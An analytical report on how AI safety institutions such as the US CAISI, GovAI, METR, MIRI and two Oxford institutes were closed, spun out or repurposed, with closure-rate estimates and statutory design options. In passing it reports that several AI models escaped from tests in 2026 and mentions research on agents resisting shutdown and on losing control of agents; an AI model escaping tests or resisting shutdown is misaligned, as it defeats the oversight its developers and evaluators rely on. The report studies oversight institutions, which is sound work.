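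On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions about AI. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

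A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his job. If the official is right, the White House was already helping to run the center when Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing in June, and the October plan extended an existing arrangement.

It is unclear whether the three officials have moved. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November described only an informal request that the center's officials report to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

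### What the center still published

In the same story, the Associated Press reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research". This seems to conflict with NIST's website, which lists a July assessment of a Chinese model and guidance documents under the CAISI name, but the dates explain most of the discrepancy.

The center assessed GLM-5.2 entirely after the reported pause. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and the center finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The center found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

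Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August. They gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and measured how far it got in turning each into a working attack. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target machine. The best American models reached that stage for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

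The joint report therefore gave the public new results on American models' ability to attack computer systems, one of the administration's main worries in June. The White House may have temporarily lifted the pause, exempted reports on Chinese models, or approved reports one by one. An exemption for Chinese models would have left the pause with little effect, because the center's main public assessments since 2025 had all been of Chinese models. Case-by-case approval fits the dates better, but nobody has confirmed it.

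NIST's public pages list no newer model assessment, but they are incomplete. The center's own page omitted the Kimi K3 report in late November, and NIST's list of AI news omitted the GLM-5.2 report in early December. The Associated Press was still probably right about model assessments. When its story appeared, the center had gone more than 15 weeks without a new one, compared with 11 weeks between its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

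Other kinds of work did reach the public. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the center under a February 2025 agreement. The government chose the subject, and the questions cover knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Because Scale published these results, they are weak evidence of what the center could release on its own.

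The center also issued two guidance documents as CAISSI. One is a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The other covers how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing, a timely subject because several models had escaped from tests over the summer. Both must have been issued between the end of September and 5 December, but it is unclear whether this was before or after the Associated Press story. They resemble earlier work such as CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March. Such guidance explains how to run a test but does not include results for any company's model.

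| Kind of output | Dates in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May; GLM-5.2, 17 July; Kimi K3, 23 July | Continued after the June order, then apparently stopped |
| Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Not among the key findings on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 | Stopped, according to Khanna |
| Tests of American models before release | Continuing in July | Results not public |
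| Benchmarks made with a company | DualChem, 28 October | Continued, with the company as publisher |
| Guidance on testing | Draft open until 31 March; two documents between October and early December | Resumed, or never stopped |

### Lost independence or more influence?

Critics of the move toward the White House told the Associated Press that it could politicize decisions on issues from cybersecurity to biological weapons. They fear officials will alter or withhold the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others think being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

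If the critics are right, reports that embarrass an American company or the administration are likely to come out late, in weaker form or never. The center might also treat companies differently depending on their relations with the president, and experienced researchers would have reason to leave. If the optimists are right, the center is likely to get a permanent director and a larger budget, and its results are likely to start affecting what happens to models, for instance by delaying a release until the developer fixes a flaw.

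The evidence so far favours the critics, though not on every point. If the Post's sources are right, a political quarrel counted for more than technical qualifications in Burns's removal. Cairncross, one of the two officials the center's leaders would report to, had helped stop its public reports. But the reported motive was fear of misuse, and OpenAI had asked the government to strengthen the center only a week earlier, so the pause is weak evidence of deference to industry. Such deference also doesn't explain the missing findings on Chinese propaganda, which would have embarrassed only American companies' rivals.

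The optimists are right that the center needed more influence. It was a small unit inside the Commerce Department, and its tests of Mythos had little effect on the decision about Mythos. However, Kratsios and Cairncross were apparently helping to manage the center by then, so their involvement did not bring it much influence during those months. Its annual allocation was still $10 million in November. The administration had proposed a larger budget for 2027 well before the October plan, so an increase would not show that the move had worked. The Associated Press also mentions departures from the center but does not say how many people left or why.

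Both predictions could come true, with the center gaining money and a real say over releases while the public learns less about what it finds. The Associated Press compares the center with the government's car safety testers, who publish their crash results and set national standards. If the center's results stay secret, the best safeguard would be to let someone outside the White House, such as a congressional committee with security clearance, compare the staff's findings with how officials acted on them.

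## Organizations that left their host or changed purpose by choice

In most of the cases so far, a host or patron closed, absorbed or renamed an institution. A list of such cases is a poor guide to why institutions fail, because it leaves out those that lasted, which may have had the same weaknesses. Open Philanthropy, for example, was a major funder of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which all began at Oxford. Only the two institutes have closed, so dependence on that funder can't be the whole explanation. Fixed-term contracts don't fully explain the closures either. Both institutes used them, but so does Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which was still hiring in 2026.

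Finding out whether a feature makes institutes more likely to close requires comparing closure rates with and without it. Suppose that 40 of 50 institutes relied on a single large funder, and that 8 of those 40 closed, as did 2 of the other 10. Eight of the ten closed institutes relied on a single funder, but the closure rate was 20% in both groups, so relying on one funder made no difference.

The organizations below are well known partly because they lasted, so this selection is biased toward survivors. A team that split from its university and ran out of money within a year would probably have left little trace. These examples show that an organization can survive leaving its host, but not how often this happens.

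### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI succeeded two earlier research groups, at Oxford and Yale. In 2021 Dafoe was offered a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI told supporters that the offer had prompted its departure from Oxford, because the university would not let Dafoe hold both jobs. The hiring freeze was already in force and may have made the decision easier, but GovAI could have left for these reasons without foreseeing the institute's closure.

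GovAI left Oxford in June 2021 and relaunched as a nonprofit that October, keeping its name, its mission and most of its research agenda. It had to form a board and raise money, so its Oxford budget probably did not transfer automatically. It is unclear how many of the Oxford staff moved with it. At the relaunch, GovAI said it would use the greater flexibility of its new structure to bring more people into the field. It also advertised for a chief of staff, whom it would have needed the faculty's consent to hire at Oxford.

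After leaving the university, GovAI still depended heavily on one funder. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy had therefore provided about four-fifths of that money. If it had withdrawn, GovAI would have been in serious trouble, because there was no university to pay salaries in the meantime.

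GovAI has done well since the split. In June 2025 it moved from Oxford to a new office in London, where it expected more chances to collaborate. Its researchers have published in *Science*, in the political science journal *International Organization* and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. GovAI's list of these venues covers its whole history, so it does not show whether academic output rose or fell after the split.

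GovAI's main losses were the Oxford name, which senior staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had been unwilling to give up, and the full-time attention of its founder, Dafoe. His move also created a possible conflict of interest, since GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage AI and he now worked for one of those companies. GovAI published its approach to such conflicts when it relaunched.

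### METR's rules about money

METR's separation from its host, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was planned. In 2023 the team, then called ARC Evals, announced that its "incubation period" was ending and that it would become a standalone nonprofit. ARC was a small nonprofit with similar aims, so leaving it did not require the team to give up a famous name or negotiate with faculty.

Its new name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It also developed an early version of a policy under which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

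METR takes no money from AI companies. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder was once open to donations from individual employees of those companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. The rule is now stricter, and according to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Much of the new money in AI safety comes from the AI industry, so METR's policy rules out a large source of funding. METR also competes with those companies for staff, and its founder has said that fundraising limits its recruiting, especially as the companies' pay has risen sharply.

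METR's donors are unusually varied for the field. Its first large-scale support came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. METR names 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff, so it is probably about as large as the Future of Humanity Institute was at its peak.

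METR still depends on AI companies for things other than money, namely access to their models and a significant amount of free use, which it needs for its research. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, METR acknowledged that it relies on good working relationships with companies. This reliance affected the pilot's design, which let companies drop out silently.

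### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest test of this arrangement ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team examined test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's internal measurements of its training runs, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask to use the unreleased models.

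Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates in the table come from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The benchmark figures use an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

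| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That does not contradict the lower figures, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run, and the experiment may then fail.

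Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, and an account of how to speed up AI research might well be dangerous in a competitor's hands. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

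The public still learned something that no outsider could have found alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report that METR read, and called it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. METR's decision to publish this suggests that it did not exist only to please Anthropic.

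METR's terms had improved over the year. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. For the November assessment, METR saw far more evidence and could say whether its findings depended on redacted material. The greater access let METR learn more, including more that it could not publish.

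Anthropic widened METR's access further in October, while the assessment was still under way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

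Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

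Gyges wrote this before the November assessment, which partly answers the second objection because close ties did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome finding. The last objection still holds. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and METR's only sanction is to tell the public. METR's rules on donations protect it from companies that offer money but do not stop a company from withdrawing access.

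### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organizations to work on AI alignment. It changed its purpose in 2024. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time, so they made public communication and policy the top priority. Malo Bourgon, previously the chief operating officer, became chief executive.

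MIRI's new goal was to persuade major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide, because it believed that nothing less would prevent misaligned systems from destroying humanity. Most policy groups ask for something that a government might grant in the next year or two, but MIRI saw little point in asking for moderate measures that it expected to fail.

In a discussion of MIRI's strategy update, one reader asked whether people hired for their technical ability and their optimism about alignment could turn to outreach. MIRI mostly dealt with this by creating new teams, one for communications and one for technical research on governance. A member of the communications team, replying to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before, and that changing direction was a large part of why MIRI had looked quiet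 from outside in 2024.

MIRI's best-known product since then is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a bestseller. MIRI has not come close to its policy goal. No major power has stopped frontier development, and METR's figures suggest that at least one leading company has sped up. Calls for a slowdown have become much more common, including one from Amodei in September 2026, though he wants to pace development, not shut it down. The events of 2026, including AI systems that escaped from tests, would also have worried people even without MIRI. The book may have prepared some readers to take those events seriously, but this effect is hard to measure.

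Whether the change was right depends mainly on whether alignment research could succeed in time. Those who think it could will count MIRI's technical programme as a loss, much like OpenAI's Superalignment team. But MIRI's leaders made the decision themselves and explained it publicly, while the Superalignment team's leaders lost an argument with their employer. A list of closures would omit both MIRI and the research it gave up, because MIRI is still open under the same name.

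MIRI can say things that METR can't, because METR would find it very hard to demand a worldwide shutdown while its staff worked inside Anthropic. But MIRI knows much less about what the companies are doing. It has no special access to unreleased models, and a company has little reason to grant any to a group that wants to shut it down. American law also limits how much a charity may lobby, which restricts MIRI's work in Washington. At the end of 2024, MIRI had reserves for about two years and was unsure about funding after that (MIRI 2024).

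### Two university centres that stayed

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, through philosophy, economics and later psychology. AI was one of its many subjects, and its researchers worked directly on AI safety, including how to design an AI agent that will not resist being switched off. Like the Future of Humanity Institute, it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but it was a much more conventional academic body. It published in respected journals, held lectures and workshops, and ran a programme for young economists who went on to places such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

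The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after its neighbour. It announced the closure on its website but gave no reason. Funding is one possible cause. Open Philanthropy had given the institute about £2.1 million for operating costs and later added about £2.4 million, so it relied heavily on a funder that could stop at any time. The faculty may also have wanted it to close, or its leaders may have decided that it had run its course.

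The Global Priorities Institute's closure weakens two conclusions that one might draw from the Future of Humanity Institute's, namely that a more conventional institute would have been safe at Oxford and that ties to effective altruism did no harm there. The second conclusion rested on the Global Priorities Institute's survival. Two institutes with those ties have now closed in the same faculty within a year and a half, which is suspicious but not proof, since they also shared a major funder. Staying inside the university let the Global Priorities Institute keep its academic standing to the end but did not prevent its closure.

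The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which a Future of Humanity Institute administrator helped set up in 2012, has outlasted that institute. In November 2023, CSER and two centres that study AI became founding parts of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). CSER kept its name and its director. The larger institute now handles at least some of its hiring, work that had overwhelmed the small faculty office at Oxford.

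It has also changed directors without closing. The Future of Life Institute funded a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023, according to that institute's *University of Cambridge*. By 2026 the director was Sonja Amadae, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, had the same director from its founding to its closure.

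Teaching probably helps too. The centre contributes to a master's degree in global risk and resilience, and in 2026 it was looking for an assistant professor to teach on it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*. A university that closes a research group loses some papers and grants, and if the group teaches a popular degree, the university also has to find someone else to teach the students. The Future of Humanity Institute's first researchers had no teaching duties, which left them time to think, but it also meant Oxford had one less reason to keep them.

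The centre has given up some of its focus in exchange for security. In April 2026 it advertised a post on a programme that helps public servants find academic research, with money from the national research funder UKRI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026). Public funding makes the centre less dependent on a few rich donors, and the work is useful, but it is not closely related to preventing human extinction.

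## How fragile these bodies were, and why

Two institutes in the same Oxford faculty closed 15 months apart, and OpenAI broke up three teams in less than two years. But AI safety bodies are unusually fragile only if similar organizations tend to last longer. Political scientists have measured how long government agencies survive, and there is some evidence for university research centres. Company teams are harder to study because they leave few public records.

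### How long other organizations last

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the US agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Only about 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared, or roughly 0.3% a year. But his method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, and he admitted that his selection strongly favoured long-lived bodies.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this problem by following 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, including those that soon closed. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. The article gives this share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8% ended per year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

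*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) studied 63 bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, when the government was founding agencies quickly in response to an economic crisis. Nineteen lasted five years or less, and 16 still existed in 2007.

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) followed 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers. They counted even a change of name as an ending, because a new name can lead people to reconsider what they expect of a body. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, a review of 12 studies by Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), reports that 58% of the bodies ended within 23 years by that definition.

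| Study | Bodies | What counts as an ending | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies of 1923, checked in 1973 | Disappearance | About 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 US bodies founded 1933–1936, followed to 2007 | Abolition, merger or split | 2.5% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies founded 1946–1997 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | 3.8% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British bodies, 1985–2008 | Abolition, merger, split or new name | At least 2.5% |

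The British rate is a minimum because it divides the share of bodies that ended by the full 23 years, although many existed for only part of that time. Kuipers and colleagues appear to use the same shortcut in their annual figures for several studies. Their figure for Lewis's agencies is 1.2%, less than a third of the rate based on the years those agencies actually existed.

The risk of closure also changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians learn about an agency mainly from occasional failures and tend to wait until they know more before closing it, because closure is costly and hard to reverse. In the American data, the risk peaked about five years after an agency's founding. If AI bodies follow this pattern, the British and American institutes, which turned three in November 2026, have not yet reached the age of highest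 risk. Other studies disagree about whether new agencies are safer or more vulnerable than older ones.

University research centres seem fairly durable once established. The US National Science Foundation funds engineering research centres for about ten years and then expects them to support themselves. *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) found that 27 of the 33 centres that had completed their funding were still running, though more than 80% of the survivors had less money than before. A grant summary on Grantome puts survival at about 65% for centres in a related programme that joins universities with companies.

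These figures can't give an annual closure rate without the date each centre lost its grant. They also leave out centres that failed before their funding ended. Still, they suggest that universities often keep a research centre after its main funder leaves. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, closed with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

### A closure rate for AI safety bodies

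The annual closure rate is the share of institutions open at the start of a year that close during it. For a small group of short-lived institutions, it is better to divide closures by institution-years, the total time that all the institutions existed. A count of the institutions open each 1 January would miss the FTX Future Fund, for example, because it opened in February 2022 and collapsed that November.

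The table covers nine bodies up to early December 2026. Where the founding month is unclear, the figure is the final year minus the founding year.

| Institution | Years of existence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 19 | Closed |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 14 | Open |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 8 | Spun out, open |
| Global Priorities Institute | 7 | Closed |
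| METR | 4 | Spun out, open |
| UK AI Safety Institute and successor | 3.1 | Repurposed, open |
| US AI Safety Institute and successors | 3.1 | Repurposed, then renamed again, open |
| Superalignment team | 0.9 | Absorbed |
| FTX Future Fund | 0.8 | Closed |

Three closures in about 60 institution-years make an annual rate of 5%. The rate more than doubles if absorption and repurposing also count as endings. The last column below shows the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count (a 95% confidence interval).

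| What counts as an ending | Endings | Annual rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 3 | 5% | 1–15% |
| Closure or absorption | 4 | 7% | 2–17% |
| Also repurposing and renaming | 7 | 12% | 5–24% |
| Also spin-outs | 9 | 15% | 7–28% |

The last row treats METR's planned independence as an ending, which seems wrong if the question is whether the work survived. But some researchers count a change of parent organization as an ending because they want to measure how often politicians intervene. Neither government institute has ended by Lewis's definition, since each changed its name and some of its functions but stayed in the same place at the time. By Greasley and Hanretty's definition, the British institute ended once and the American one twice.

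The closure rate of 5% is slightly above Lewis's 3.8%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. At Lewis's rate, we would expect 2.3 closures in 60 institution-years, and three or more would occur about 40% of the time. We would need more than 1,000 institution-years of data to distinguish the two rates with any confidence. The range for closures alone is wide enough to include both 1% a year, at which nine out of ten bodies would survive a decade, and 15% a year, at which only two out of ten would.

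Even those ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the closures were independent and the bodies were a random sample. The two Oxford institutes shared a faculty and a major funder. All nine bodies are well known, some because they closed and others because they lasted. Adding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which dates from 2000, would lower the closure rate to 3.5%.

The table also leaves out company teams with unclear founding dates or a disputed connection to safety. If OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, Microsoft's ethics and society team and Meta's Responsible AI team lasted five years on average, adding them would raise the rate for closures and absorptions from 7% to 10%. A shorter average would raise it further.

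Comparing the hosts' closure rates would be even less useful. The two government institutes have existed for a combined 6.2 years without closing. At Lewis's rate, there would be a 79% chance of no closures in that time, so their survival is almost no evidence about whether governments are safer hosts. To compare hosts, we have to look at how each institution got into trouble.

### Universities

Control over hiring explains how a university can close an institute, but not why it would want to. Oxford's control of hiring let it close the Future of Humanity Institute without dismissing anyone, though no public evidence shows that a hiring freeze came before the Global Priorities Institute's closure. Cambridge has the same power over the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which has outlasted both Oxford institutes.

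Overheads, the part of a grant that pays for a university's administration and buildings, could supply a motive. A large grant creates work for the faculty office that handles contracts and payments, but if the overheads go mainly to the central university, the office gets no extra staff to do it. This might fit the Future of Humanity Institute, which overwhelmed its faculty office, but it is unclear how Oxford divided the overheads from the record grant of 2018. The explanation fits the Global Priorities Institute less well, because its two known operating grants totaled only about a third of that award.

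A lack of allies in the department is a stronger explanation. The Future of Humanity Institute's relations with its faculty deteriorated after 2018, and its staff tried to move to another faculty. Williams and Lewis found that engineering centres were more likely to survive when their university valued them, a core group of professors remained committed, and the university wanted to keep their teaching. This evidence comes largely from the centres' directors, who may underestimate their own mistakes, but it is consistent with the experience of the Cambridge centre, which helps to teach a master's degree.

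The closure of the Global Priorities Institute is again hard to explain, because its conventional academic style should have made it easier to find allies in a philosophy faculty. Until someone does explain it, any account of what went wrong at Oxford can cover only one of the two institutes.

### Companies

OpenAI's Superalignment team competed with product teams for computing power and repeatedly lost. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team even though that team did not depend on large training runs. Competition for computing power is therefore especially a problem for technical teams that need to experiment on large models, and it can't explain why companies closed teams that mainly gave advice.

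Commercial deadlines better explain the Microsoft case, since the company broke up most of the team while rushing to release new models. But deadlines do not always override a safety team, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Microsoft's team advised designers, whereas OpenAI's safety staff ran tests that were already part of the release process.

Some of these teams also depended on a single executive. Superalignment lost its access to decision-makers when Sutskever left OpenAI's board, and AGI Readiness ended when Miles Brundage resigned. Google's Ethical AI group, however, survived the loss of both its leaders because the company put it under a vice president. A leader's departure makes it easier for a company to dissolve a team, but the company can also appoint a successor.

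Deadlines and departures affect most teams in a technology company, and a company can close a team without a law, a faculty vote or a bankruptcy court. We would therefore expect company safety teams to be short-lived even if executives took safety seriously.

### Governments

The American institute faced almost every political risk that the agency studies identify. It was very young and had not been created by statute. Lewis estimates that agencies created by statute are about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The estimated risk rises by about 67% when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded, and roughly doubles when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. Both conditions applied to the institute from January 2025, and together they more than triple the estimated risk.

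Tripling Lewis's average rate would mean that about one agency in eight ends each year. The institute's survival in 2025 was therefore the most likely outcome, despite news reports that cuts would gut it. The new administration could, however, easily change the institute's name and mandate.

Bodies created by executive action do seem more fragile. According to Boin and colleagues, the eight New Deal bodies that began by executive or departmental order lasted an average of 8.5 years, compared with 31.3 for the rest. Eight is a small number, and some of these bodies may have had only temporary tasks. But Trump's repeal of Biden's order did not abolish the AI institute, and a statute does not guarantee survival. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology, and closed it in 1995. The office is probably the closest American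 precedent for a government body that studies AI. Carpenter and Lewis write that many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, but could act only after they won control of Congress.

Probationary employment explains less of these bodies' fragility than it first seemed to. Some of NIST's semiconductor staff lost their jobs in early 2025 because they were on probation, but the AI institute's technical staff did not lose theirs for that reason.

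An agency that depends on annual funding can be closed quickly, whatever its legal status. In 1995 Congress refused to fund the Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century. The government dismantled it within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The American AI center faces the same risk because its 2026 allocation set a maximum but no minimum. Annual funding reflects politicians' preferences, so it can also help an institution. The British institute has grown since its change of name, and the White House proposed more money for the American center in 2027.

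Association with one party could explain the American change of 2025 but not the British one. Labour kept an institute that the Conservatives had founded, and renamed it only after seven months in office. This is consistent with Greasley and Hanretty's finding that a change of party did not affect the risk of closure for British public bodies. Their study covered bodies at arm's length from ministers, while the AI institute was part of a department, so the comparison is only suggestive.

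The party that creates a body can also threaten it. Democrats created all of the New Deal bodies that ended, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of them. The administration that gave the American center its new mandate also caused its problems in 2026, when the center lost two directors and, according to several reports, its freedom to publish. In Britain, a Labour government abolished the institute's host department with no change in the governing party.

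### Bad management, scandal or ordinary reorganization

An institution's own management can be as important as its host. *Factors in the Success or Failure of Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers*, a study of 23 centres, identified 22 factors that seemed to contribute to success or failure, including relations with the university, internal management, research strategy and the personal qualities of founders and managers. The Future of Humanity Institute fits this explanation well, because former staff describe poor delegation and careless relations with the faculty. There is much less evidence of bad management at Superalignment.

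In Oxford's case, bad management and a reluctant host are hard to separate. The institute might have survived if it had been more careful, or if its faculty had had a larger office and tolerated its mistakes. Either change could have been enough, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame.

Scandal is a poor general explanation for why these bodies closed or changed, though it clearly ended the FTX Future Fund, which depended on money from fraud. The Future of Humanity Institute was in decline before its director's old email became public, and no scandal led to the renaming of either government institute. Google's dismissal of its two AI ethics leaders caused a scandal, but the company kept their group.

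Accounts of AI safety usually give too little weight to ordinary reorganization. In 2025 Duke University reviewed 27 of its research centres and decided to close three, including a behavioural science centre that had completed more than 2,000 studies. Duke's *Evaluation of Interdisciplinary Research Centers Results in Sunsetting of Three Units* lists the committee's criteria as research quality, engagement with faculty and students, strategic priorities, long-term prospects and "reasonable administrative requirements". The Future of Humanity Institute would probably have done badly on the administrative criterion, regardless of the quality of its ideas. But Duke announced its criteria and gave the centres closing dates, while Oxford let its institute shrink for more than three years and never published a detailed explanation.

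Comparing safety teams with neighbouring teams can help distinguish ordinary reorganization from hostility to safety work. At NIST, the semiconductor offices lost more people in March 2025 than the AI institute did, which suggests that the firings were not mainly an attack on AI safety. The mandate three months later is better evidence of a political choice, because the administration wrote it for that institute alone. Microsoft's ethics team lost its last members in company-wide layoffs, but its closure was less routine than this suggests, because the company had already dispersed most of the team.

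OpenAI is harder to judge by this test. The company grew and reorganized quickly, and it is unclear how many of its other research teams dissolved while it was breaking up Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. If most small teams there lasted only a year or two, the number of safety teams it disbanded would be weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

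## How to design an organization to survive the loss of host, funder or patron

The Future of Humanity Institute had money but could not hire. Lightcone had no host to stop it from hiring, but it ran out of money. The American center kept its budget but apparently lost much of its freedom to publish. A safeguard against one of these losses may not help against another, and every safeguard has drawbacks.

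### A basis in law

A minister or department head who creates an institute by decision can usually end it the same way, but only the legislature can abolish an institute created by statute. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argued that Congress should permanently authorize the American testing body and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte to authorize the center. A draft from nine days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), shows how much a statute can leave to officials' discretion. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The director could publish the center's evaluations but would not have to. If this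 draft had been law in early 2026, the administration could still have removed Collin Burns within days and pressed his successor to stop publishing. Had it been law in 2025, though, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have rewritten the center's mandate on his own authority.

The draft contained some protection against neglect. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The secretary would report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. These provisions would make it harder to run the center down unnoticed, as Oxford did with its institute.

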